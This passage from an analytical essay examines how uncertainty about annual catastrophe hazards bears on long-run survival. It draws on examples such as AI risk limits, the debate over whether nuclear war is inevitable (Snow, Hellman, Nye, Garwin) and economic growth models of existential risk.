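Others reject the correction altogether. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, describes an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers there who already have the historical record learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour. By the same argument, people who already know how long humanity has survived learn nothing more from the fact that they exist. The dispute hardly matters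 for AI yet, because a four-year record rules out so little even at face value.

In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) make a more pessimistic argument. If many civilisations lasted long and grew enormous, most observers would live in one of those, so the fact that we live in a young and small one is evidence that few do. Suppose that a long-lived civilisation has a million times as many members as a short-lived one, and that every possible fraction of long-lived civilisations seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that ours will be long-lived then falls from 50% to about 7%. But the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. In two of the paper's examples, which assign different probabilities to a very large number of threats, the chance of long life is about 2% and 4 in a million. The effect disappears if people should reason as though they were drawn at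 random from all the observers who might have existed, an assumption on which Gerig and colleagues say they disagree among themselves.

### Averaging over possible hazards

Since the record is consistent with many hazards, a reasonable person will spread their belief over several. This is different from believing that the hazard equals their average.

Suppose someone gives 50% credence to a hazard of 0.1% a year forever, and 50% to the same hazard for a century followed by no hazard. The probability of surviving forever is zero in the first case and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, in the second, so the overall probability is about 45%. Averaging the two hazards instead would give 0.05% a year after the first century, and compounding that figure would bring the probability of surviving forever to zero.

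| Method | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the survival probabilities | 90.5% | 63.6% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Average the hazards, then compound | 90.5% | 57.7% | 0.6% | 0 |

The first row is correct. The second is wrong because it keeps the odds at 50:50 forever, although survival is more likely in the world that has become safe. By year 1,100, a survivor should have lowered their credence in the permanent hazard from 50% to 27%, and their estimate of the hazard from 0.05% to 0.027%. The estimate keeps falling towards zero as long as they survive.

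Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the corresponding result for interest rates. To value a dollar centuries from now when the future interest rate is unknown, he calculated the discount factor (the present value of that dollar) under each possible rate and averaged those factors, not the rates. High rates shrink the dollar's present value so quickly that they soon contribute almost nothing to the average, and the effective rate therefore falls over time towards the lowest possible rate. His proof allows that lowest rate to be zero.

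The same mathematics applies here, with the hazard in place of the interest rate and the survival probability in place of the discount factor. Economists have disputed whether to average discount factors, but that question doesn't arise for survival, because the overall probability of surviving is by definition the average of the survival probabilities in each case, weighted by credence.

The researcher Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result in reply to a forum post, "The discount rate is not zero", which had argued that the risk of catastrophe would stay above zero in the long term. Shulman thinks it more than 50% likely that a surviving civilisation will reach a robustly safe state. He argues that this credence makes civilisation's life expectancy almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were guaranteed. Expecting a short future, he says, would require "99%+++" credence that civilisation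 will never reach such a state.

He adds the plus signs because even a small credence in reaching a safe state can make the mean wait much longer. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives a mean wait of 1,000 years. If a safe civilisation would last a billion years, a one-in-a-million credence in reaching that state adds another 1,000 years. A 1% credence raises the mean to about 10 million years.

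But at 1% credence there is still a 99% chance of catastrophe on the ordinary timescale, with a median wait of about 700 years. Shulman's argument is about life expectancy, which a small chance of an immense future can dominate. That small chance adds much less to the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which can be no higher than the credence that the cumulative hazard is finite. The cumulative hazard can be finite only if the "lowest plausible rate" is zero or falls towards zero fast enough. If the lowest plausible hazard is a constant 1 in 100 million a year, catastrophe is still certain eventually, and Weitzman's result affects only its expected timing.

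### Certain catastrophe with an infinite mean wait

People may be unsure of the hazard without giving any credence to a hazard of exactly zero. A standard way to express this is the gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with a shape k and a scale that a number of years β sets. If a person's belief about a constant hazard follows this distribution, then

survival probability after t years = (β / (β + t))ᵏ,

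and the estimated hazard for someone who has survived t years is k / (β + t).

With k = 1 and β = 1,000 years, the first estimate is 0.1% a year, and it falls with each year survived, almost exactly like the earlier series 1/991, 1/992, 1/993 and so on. Catastrophe is again certain and the mean wait is again infinite, even though every hazard the person considers possible is constant. The mean is infinite because the distribution puts so much credence on hazards very close to zero. If k is above 1, less credence lies near zero, and the mean wait is a finite β/(k − 1) years. With k = 2 and β = 2,000 years, the first estimate is still 0.1% a year, but the mean wait is 2,000 years.

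The same difficulty arises in economics, where Weitzman's later chapter *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that even a small probability of a discount rate near zero can make expected total future climate damage approach infinity. In the study of behaviour, a known constant hazard would justify discounting later rewards by the same percentage for each year of delay. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) found that people's actual preferences look more like a response to a hazard that falls with delay, and that uncertainty of the k = 1 form would account for them.

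With k = 1 and β equal to the age so far, the survival formula above also matches a well-known rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. He reasoned that, without special information, people should expect to be observing a thing at a random point in its lifetime. *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on societal collapse, recounts that he inferred with 95% confidence that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, limits he got by dividing and multiplying the species' age of 200,000 years by 39. The rule's results depend heavily on when the clock starts. If it starts with ChatGPT, the rule gives between five weeks and 156 years before an AI catastrophe. Gott's condition about special information probably rules out that use, since there are reasons to think that the first years of a new technology are not a random moment in its history.

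Even a tiny constant hazard, added to the uncertain one, makes an infinite mean wait finite. Suppose the added hazard is 1 in 100 million a year, from any source. With k = 1 and β = 1,000, the mean wait drops from infinity to about 11,000 years. The survival probabilities for the next few thousand years barely change, so they are a better guide than the mean.

### A limit on estimated risk

A regulator who enforces a rolling-period limit can only estimate the true hazard. When people use the limit in full, uncertainty about that hazard does not soften the long-run result the way it did in the 50:50 mixture.

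If an assessor expects to report a risk of exactly p every year, each time taking account of everything known by then, including survival so far, the probability they assign to surviving t years must be (1 − p)ᵗ, the product of the yearly survival probabilities. Uncertainty about the hazard doesn't change this result, because p is already an average over the possible hazards. Someone who is very unsure of the hazard but expects to report 0.1% every year must therefore assign the same 37% probability to surviving 1,000 years as someone who knows the hazard is exactly 0.1% a year.

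An uncertain assessor would not normally expect the estimate to stay constant, though. If nothing else changes, each safe year is evidence for the lower hazards, so the estimate should fall. A near miss or other bad news can raise it again in a particular year, but an assessor cannot expect bad news every year, because anyone who did should already have raised the estimate. So unless the assessor was certain of the hazard from the start, an estimate that predictably stays level means that people keep adding new risk or that existing systems are becoming more dangerous.

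A permanent limit on estimated risk lets developers add new risks as the estimate for existing systems falls. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year, and an assessor gives 10% credence to today's AI systems carrying a permanent hazard of 1% a year and 90% to their carrying none. The estimated risk is then 0.1% a year, the most the limit allows. If nobody adds any risk, the chance of surviving forever is 90%, and the estimate falls to 0.039% a year after 100 years without a catastrophe. But the limit is still 0.1%, so by then developers could have added new risks of about 0.061% a year. If they add risk as fast as the limit allows, they comply every year, but the estimate stays at 0.1% and the chance of surviving forever drops from 90% to zero.

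People who compound published estimates can make the opposite mistake. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century. Ismam, a forum writer with an actuarial background, converted this and the book's other estimates into hazards at each moment. With the AI hazard held constant after the first 100 years, the expected time to catastrophe was 194 years. A commenter objected that Ord's figures already include his uncertainty about the underlying rate, so treating them as known rates overstates how fast risk builds up for a world that keeps surviving. The objection is sound, because a 10% estimate for one century could describe either a lasting state risk or the risk of a single transition.

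Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) tried to measure how much such assumptions matter by estimating the probability that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years under three kinds of model. In the first, a time of perils, the hazard is high now but later falls to a very low level and stays there. In the second, civilisation moves at random between states while several risks compete to end it. In the third, the hazard depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop. He took the natural hazard from the bound of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which he describes as the only quantity in the exercise that evidence closely constrains. He then fitted the models to forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and practised forecasters debated such risks.

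The median probability of collapse ranged from about 1% to about 49%. Nearly all of this spread came from the choice of model, and it was wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Part of it may come from a difference in the question, since he labels the lowest figure "post-alignment", which suggests it assumes people have already solved the problem of controlling AI. He concludes that any single figure for such long horizons mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions about how the hazard changes over time. Forecasts to 2100 could hardly show which of those assumptions is right, just as an audit of the first decade could not tell the compliant hazard paths apart.

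## The same argument in the debate over nuclear war

Decades before anyone proposed a limit on AI risk, scientists argued that a small chance of nuclear war every year, for as long as the weapons existed, was bound to lead to war. The same calculation applies to the first nuclear war, with the hazard now meaning the probability of nuclear war in a year, given none before it. This holds even though nuclear war need not be a terminal event, since it might stay limited and people might survive even a large one.

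### From a deadline to a revolver

In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", as Joseph Nye recounts in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023). Nye, a Harvard political scientist who ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, calls this an exaggeration. Snow was a little more careful in the speech itself, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He said that if the nuclear powers accepted limits on their weapons, beginning with an end to testing, they would run a finite risk. If they did not, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He reasoned that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness, and he claimed "the certainty of statistical truth" for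 this idea.

By 1970 no bomb had gone off since Snow's prediction except in tests. This counts only partly against his deadline, because not all his conditions held. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but few other states followed. Nye notes that Kennedy had predicted up to twenty nuclear states within a decade, and even now there are only nine.

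The failed deadline is very weak evidence against the idea that a renewed risk eventually leads to war. A 99% chance of war within ten years requires a hazard of about 37% a year. If the hazard was 1% a year, there was still a 90% chance of avoiding war for those ten years.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known as an inventor of public-key cryptography, made the argument without predicting when war would come. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), he described the world as being in one of two states, global war or everything short of it. The world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and left it in 1918 and 1945. He argued that nuclear weapons had made global war an "absorbing state", one that a process can enter but never leave. He assumed that nobody would survive, without claiming to have proved it, because he thought engineers should assume the worst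 case when lives are at stake.

Hellman compared deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder before each pull, has a 97.4% chance of dying within 20 pulls. In a later chapter, *Nuclear War*, he gave the revolver 600 chambers, so the player lasts a hundred times as long on average. At one pull a day, the player still has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and about a 95% chance of dying within five years.

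Hellman treats every small war, computer error and false alert as a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and he counts 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States alone in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He therefore thought that it would not be enough to freeze the world's arsenals or even cut them from 50,000 weapons to 25,000. Reducing the chance that each such event starts a nuclear war would delay the war but not prevent it. He thought even abolishing every weapon would be insufficient, because people would still know how to build them and would be under great pressure to do so in the next war.

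Hellman's way out was a third state, a world beyond war, which is also absorbing because nations in it have given up war for good. Adding this state makes smaller reforms more valuable than his revolver analogy suggests. Suppose that each year brings a probability p of nuclear war and a probability r of reaching the safe state. The chance of reaching safety first is r/(p + r). If both are 1% a year, that chance is 50%, and halving p to 0.5% raises it to 67%. So if halving the arsenals halved p, it would lower the chance that nuclear war ever happens, not just postpone it, as long as there were some chance of reaching the safe state in the meantime.

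Hellman also overstated his case in 1985 when he wrote that nuclear war is inevitable as long as its probability stays above zero, even if that probability varies with time. Successive probabilities of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on all stay above zero, yet they leave a 50% chance of surviving forever. A later article, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, adds the condition he left out: even a very low annual likelihood makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years if that likelihood is "nondecreasing".

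### If the hazard falls every year

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, calculated the eventual probability of nuclear war from an assumed starting probability and annual reduction factor. If the factor is constant, the eventual probability is below 1, whatever the starting probability. If there is no reduction, or if the reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability is 1.

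The first result follows from the rule that long-run survival requires a finite cumulative hazard. If the hazard is p this year and each year's hazard is r times the last, the total is

p + pr + pr² + pr³ + … = p/(1 − r).

Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, gave an example that Nye quotes in an article for The Strategist, *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). The hazard of nuclear war is 1% this year, and each year people reduce it to 80% of the previous year's level. Over all future years, the hazards add up to 1%/(1 − 0.8), or 5%. The exact probability of war is slightly lower, at 4.9%, because each year's hazard applies only if no war has happened yet.

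The same calculation for other starting points and rates of reduction gives these probabilities that a nuclear war ever happens:

| Annual cut in the hazard | Starting at 1% | Starting at 2% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 40.2% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 2% | 39.4% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 86.6% | 99.997% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Avenhaus and colleagues stress the importance of the reduction factor, and the table shows why. A world that starts with a 10% annual risk of war and cuts that risk by 20% each year has about the same chance of an eventual war as one that starts at 1% and cuts the risk by 2% each year.

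Garwin's schedule is very demanding because the hazard has to fall to about 1 in 900 after ten years and 1 in 80,000 after thirty, and then keep falling at the same rate. He offered it as a conditional and was not optimistic. In an interview with Kazel, *H-Bomb Physicist, Richard Garwin, Predicts 'Probable' Destruction of a City*, he said a nuclear weapon would probably destroy a city.

Reform may also slow down as people run out of easy steps, and Avenhaus and colleagues find that war is certain in this case. Suppose that people cut a 1% hazard by 20% in the first year, 16% in the second and 12.8% in the third, with each percentage cut 80% as large as the one before. The hazard falls every year, but never below about 0.35%. The percentage cuts add up to a finite total, so they leave some of the hazard in place, just as a finite total of hazards leaves some chance of survival. Nuclear war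 is eventually certain because of this hazard floor.

There can still be a chance of surviving forever if the yearly cuts in the hazard keep shrinking, though. On the earlier path of hazards 1/28², 1/29², 1/30² and so on, the yearly cut starts at about 7% and shrinks towards zero, but the chance of surviving forever is 96%.

### Nye's loaded dice

Nye rejects the comparison with coins and revolvers because it assumes that the risks in different years are independent. He argues that human interactions are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders into being more careful.

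Nye may well be right about 1963, but the argument for eventual war does not assume that the years are independent, because the hazard for 1963 already includes any effect of 1962. Learning from crises defeats the argument only if it keeps lowering the hazard fast enough for the sum over all future years to stay finite.

A simple model shows how much learning this takes. Suppose a crisis like the one in 1962 comes every 50 years on average, and each has a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, the lower of the odds Kennedy reportedly gave. After every crisis that ends peacefully, leaders take steps that permanently halve the frequency of later ones, so the average gaps are 50 years, 100 years, 200 years and so on. But another crisis always comes eventually, and the chance of surviving n of them is (2/3)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Nuclear war is therefore still certain, although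 the mean wait for it is infinite.

Now suppose that crises keep coming every 50 years, but leaders learn to handle them better, so the chance of war is 1/3 in the first crisis, 1/6 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on. The chance of never having a nuclear war is then about 47%. Leaders could learn from every crisis, as Nye hopes, but if that only made crises rarer and each one stayed as dangerous, a war would still be certain eventually.

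One crisis can also make the next more likely. Hellman argues in his chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the failed American attempt to overthrow Castro at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 contributed to the missile crisis a year later. The invasion and the covert operations that followed it helped persuade Khrushchev to offer Castro nuclear weapons, and Castro to accept them. Hellman also points to India and Pakistan, which fought wars in 1947, 1965, 1971 and 1999, the last after both had tested nuclear weapons.

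Nye concedes that a purely accidental war might fit the coin-flip model, but he adds that such wars are rare and might stay limited. If the risk of accidental war were constant, however, its rarity would only delay one, and the total risk of war could not fall below that level whatever leaders learned from crises. His point about limited wars is stronger, because the world could recover from one, and the shock might lead governments to prevent a larger war.

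Nye also makes an arithmetical mistake when he states the argument he is attacking. He writes that a 1% chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. But 8,000 years is 200 periods of 40 years, and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 87%. Reaching 99% would take about 18,300 years. The mistake doesn't affect the principle, but how urgent the problem seems depends heavily on his choice of 1% in 40 years. Nye remarks that in 8,000 years humans may have more pressing concerns than nuclear war. If the hazard is 1% a *year*, the probability of war reaches 87% after 200 years.

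He also doesn't answer the abolitionists' complaint that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. The risk doesn't have to reach zero, because a hazard that starts at 1% and halves every year gives a total probability of only about 2% over all time.

### Hellman's estimate of 1% a year

Hellman's first estimate of the hazard, in 2008, covered only crises involving Cuba. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he looked at three events that could have started such a crisis, including the deployment of American missiles in Turkey. He put the rate of such events at 6% a year, the chance that one leads to a major crisis at 33%, and the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. Multiplying these gives a hazard of about 0.2% to 1% a year. In his later chapter, Hellman remembers the lowest value for the chance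 of nuclear use as 1% rather than 10%, which would lower the bottom of the estimate to 0.02% a year.

He later preferred a simpler method that estimates only the order of magnitude of the risk. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he argues that a risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years of nuclear deterrence would then have been less than 1 in 500. He considers 0.1% a year too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. The chapter adds that if one crisis like that of 1962 every 66 years is typical, there would be about fifteen in 1,000 years, and at least one would probably lead to nuclear war. He therefore estimates the risk at about 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. He had also informally asked about 1,000 people about the two bounds,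 and the vast majority agreed with him.

Hellman justifies using near misses as evidence by comparing nuclear deterrence to the Concorde. Before its crash in July 2000, the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal accident. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst and ruptured a tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Engineers who studied the earlier failures could have seen that the aircraft was dangerous before it had a fatal accident.

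The nuclear case is harder because people disagree about how close past crises came to war, and Hellman's lower bound depends on this. If crises like the one in 1962 come once in 66 years and each has a one-in-three chance of leading to war, they contribute an annual risk of about 0.5%. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk in 1962 at only 1 in 100, which would give an annual risk of about 0.015%, well below Hellman's bound.

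Hellman replies that people who judged the danger at the time didn't know some of the most important facts. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and according to a crew member, one captain ordered his crew to arm one before another officer talked him down. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a launch in that incident. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine was never close to launching.

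Baum and colleagues approve of how Hellman breaks the path to war into steps, and they extend his approach to 14 scenarios and a list of 60 historical incidents. But they decline to give a probability, because it would require "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite mistaken. They note that some experts think many past incidents came close to nuclear war, while another argues that none since the Second World War did.

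Others have arrived at similar estimates. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate an annual probability of about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between those two countries. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, estimates that the probability of nuclear war over 66 years was more than 50%, or an average of at least 1% a year. These estimates draw on much of the same history as Hellman's, so they do not independently confirm his, and they do not all concern the same kind of war.

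The physicist David Gross has argued that the chance of nuclear war is 2% a year. Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years* quotes him as saying that people's chances of living another 50 years are "very small". At 2% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years without a nuclear war is about 36%.

Hellman now claims less than he did in 1985. He accepts that the hazard has varied greatly, and thinks the worst month of the missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant hazard for the future only because nobody can predict when the next dangerous period will come. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he limits his estimate to the coming year because major events would change the risk appreciably over a longer time. In his 2020 comments, he suggests that the highest acceptable probability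 might decrease over time, because a level of risk that is tolerable for a decade may be intolerable for a century.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The world has now gone about 80 years without a nuclear war. The chance of this depends on the hazard as follows, if the hazard was constant:

| Annual hazard | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 44.8% |
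| 0.1% | 92.3% |
| 0.01% | 99.2% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 excludes, at 95% confidence, constant hazards above about 3.7% a year. Nye is therefore right to infer from it that the annual probability is not at the high end. But it is only weak evidence against Hellman's 1%. Someone who thought in 1945 that hazards of 1% and 0.1% were equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67%. The record hardly distinguishes between 0.1% and 0.01%.

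The absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't show whether the hazard, meaning the yearly chance of such a war, has been falling. Suppose the hazard has been 0.5% every year since 1945 in one world, while in another it began at 4% and fell by 10% a year. Both worlds had about a 67% chance of reaching the present without a nuclear war, because their yearly hazards add up to nearly the same total. But if each pattern continues, the first world has less than a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear war for another 1,000 years, while the second has about a 99.99% chance of avoiding it forever.

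In the second world, the hazard would by now be about 1 in 110,000 a year. Recent history makes this hard to believe, though people who doubt that any past crisis came close to nuclear war may disagree. Hellman's list of dangerous episodes includes some from well after the Cold War. In 1999, a British general at Pristina airport in Kosovo refused an American order that he feared would lead to fighting with Russian troops, telling his superior that he would not start a third world war for him.

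## Economic models in which the hazard depends on choices

We cannot tell from the nuclear record whether the hazard has been falling, so some economists ask instead what would lead people to reduce it, and whether they would do so fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner first let the hazard depend on technology alone. They then add a planner, an idealised government that can trade income for safety.

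### Technology without policy

Without policy, the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology, A, and is above zero at every level. Technology keeps advancing and passes each level once, so the risk at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time without changing the hazard at any level, so it cannot raise the cumulative hazard.

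If the cumulative hazard is finite, any acceleration improves long-run survival. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite part of it, and catastrophe remains certain. A permanent acceleration can make the cumulative hazard finite. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year divided by A, and A starts at 1. If A rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to one over the number of years, which is too slow to make the cumulative hazard finite. If A grows by a compound 2% a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.5, and the chance of surviving forever is about 61%.

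Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard stays at whatever positive level it had when technology stopped. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard might then be lower than today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If the century were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

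Stagnation in this model stops all progress, including vaccines and research on AI safety, so it differs from a pause in building more powerful AI while other research continues. A temporary halt also adds only a finite risk. Ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year would cut the chance of surviving forever by about 1% of its value. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the work, claims that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe", but that is true only if the freeze is permanent.

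The model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has raised the hazard until now, anyone who speeds up progress for the sake of safety is acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

The planner supplies a possible reason. At each moment the planner chooses x, the fraction of potential consumption that people actually consume, so consumption is C = Ax. People give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

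δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard, α determines how strongly technology raises it when policy stays the same, and β determines how strongly sacrifice lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and put the whole gain into safety would keep the same consumption and halve its hazard.

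Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which allows the hazard to keep falling without consumption falling towards zero. They regard such a fall in consumption as another way of destroying civilisation. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

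The planner maximises expected utility, giving less weight to later years. When consumption is C, an extra unit is worth C^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly this value falls as consumption rises. Doubling consumption halves the value of the next unit at γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter at γ = 2. γ also measures aversion to risk.

As people get richer, then, giving up a unit of consumption costs them less. They also have more to lose, because a richer future is worth more. The planner balances the two when the harm from giving up a further 1% of consumption equals the benefit from the lower hazard. This gives

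C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the expected value of civilisation's future. Rearranged, the hazard is C^(1−γ)/(βv).

If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows, while v levels off, so the hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage each year. If γ equals 1, C^(1−γ) stays at 1 and v grows roughly in proportion to time, so the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time. If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) and v grow together, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1.

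That conclusion follows mathematically from three assumptions: the hazard function, steady technological growth and a planner who always chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on γ above 1 because it matches macroeconomic estimates and, they acknowledge, because it produces the important results.

There is some evidence that people value safety more as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes earlier models by Aschenbrenner and the economist Charles Jones in which a wealthy society "pivots to safety". It finds such models consistent with data that include the consumption of health services. But a person who buys medical care gets most of the benefit, whereas everyone shares the benefit of a lower extinction risk, so each person or country has a reason to leave it to others to reduce that risk.

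### One path in numbers

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, technology grows by 2% a year and the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. The other parameters are γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. Year 0 is 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible. They set the hazard in year 75, roughly the present, at about 0.1%, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern.

The planner gives up nothing for safety until about year 100, by which time the hazard has risen to nearly 0.18% a year. The hazard then falls, at first because the planner rapidly increases the sacrifice. The model's formulas imply that by year 200 people give up about 70% of potential consumption. Technology could by then support more than seven times the consumption of year 100, but people consume only about twice as much as they did that year, and the hazard has fallen to about 0.11% a year. From year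 75, the chance of surviving forever is about 65%.

Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that first grows with income and later declines. The hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years, so more than half of the cumulative hazard from year 75 onward comes after year 200. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it is unappealing for the planner to spend nothing before the peak. Changing the hazard function for small sacrifices would let spending start earlier without altering the long-run decline.

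The outcome depends heavily on γ. With the other growth and risk parameters unchanged, their formulas give:

| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 1 | Falls as one over the number of years | 0 |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | About 65% |

### Adding a constant limit

Suppose a limit of 1% risk in any ten years applies from year 75. Without it, the planner would run a risk of about 1.2% over the next decade, and about 1.8% in the decade around the peak. The planner must therefore start giving up consumption immediately, losing about 3% of potential consumption in year 75 and about a quarter in year 100. From around year 218, the planner would choose a hazard below the limit anyway, so the limit no longer has any effect. Adding up the hazards along this path gives a chance of surviving forever of about 69%, compared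 with 65% without the limit.

The hazard therefore still declines as predicted under a constant limit, provided that people remain free to run less risk than the limit permits. If they always run as much risk as it permits, the hazard stays at about 0.1% a year and the chance of surviving forever is zero, but consumption eventually grows faster, by 1% a year compared with 0.8% on the planner's preferred path.

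A planner with γ = 1.5 would refuse that bargain. One with γ = 0.5 would prefer a hazard of 0.5% a year, about five times what the limit allows, so it would use the full allowance forever. Even if people's own γ is above 1, real decisions may be closer to the second planner's. A company that keeps the profits from a risky AI system but bears only a small part of the loss if everyone dies has reason to take more risk than the planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe even by conventional economic standards.

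### Where faster progress raises the risk

In the model with policy, faster growth improves the chance of survival by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and by making the future more valuable, which leads the planner to accept stricter safety measures now. But the benefit can be small. In the numerical example, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of surviving forever by only about 0.7 percentage points.

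Growth that is too slow can eliminate that chance. If technology grows as a power of time instead of by a steady percentage, the exponent must exceed (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)), which is 5 with their numbers. Otherwise society gets richer too slowly for its spending on safety to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample in which acceleration makes survival impossible. In it, some safety measures improve with time, however fast other technology advances, so the hazard after t years is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls only as 1/√(1 + t), and catastrophe is certain. Something like this could happen with AI if safety research or international agreements take a certain number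 of years, however quickly companies build more capable systems.

Transition risk makes the effect of speed less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent it by letting the hazard depend on the rate of technological advance raised to a power ζ. At ζ = 1, each new technology carries the same risk whether it arrives alone or with others, so without policy the pace does not affect total transition risk. When ζ is above 1, developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in sequence, so acceleration raises the total.

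If the planner is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the numerical example. A threshold this high depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than measures like protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

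When both kinds of risk exist, there may be a safest speed. Suppose ten more steps of technology lead to a safe state. Until then, state risk is 0.1% a year. Transition risk is also 0.1% a year at a speed of one step a year, and it rises with the square of the speed. At one step a year, the total risk over the ten steps is about 2%. At half or twice that speed, it is about 2.5%. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* has the same structure. As quoted by 2PM, it finds that the safest growth rate can be finite but stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this rate may easily be high, and that growth and safety do not conflict below it.

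These results are about speeding up all technology at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. They also say their work is not an argument against regulation, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

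### How much risk a planner would accept

In "The AI Dilemma", the Stanford economist Jones asks when the gains from AI would justify a risk of extinction. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, please!, summarises the paper as a case for great caution if people are as averse to risk as most seem to be. Even infinite wealth might not justify the risk. The exception is AI that helps people live longer, because the gain and the possible loss are then both in years of life.

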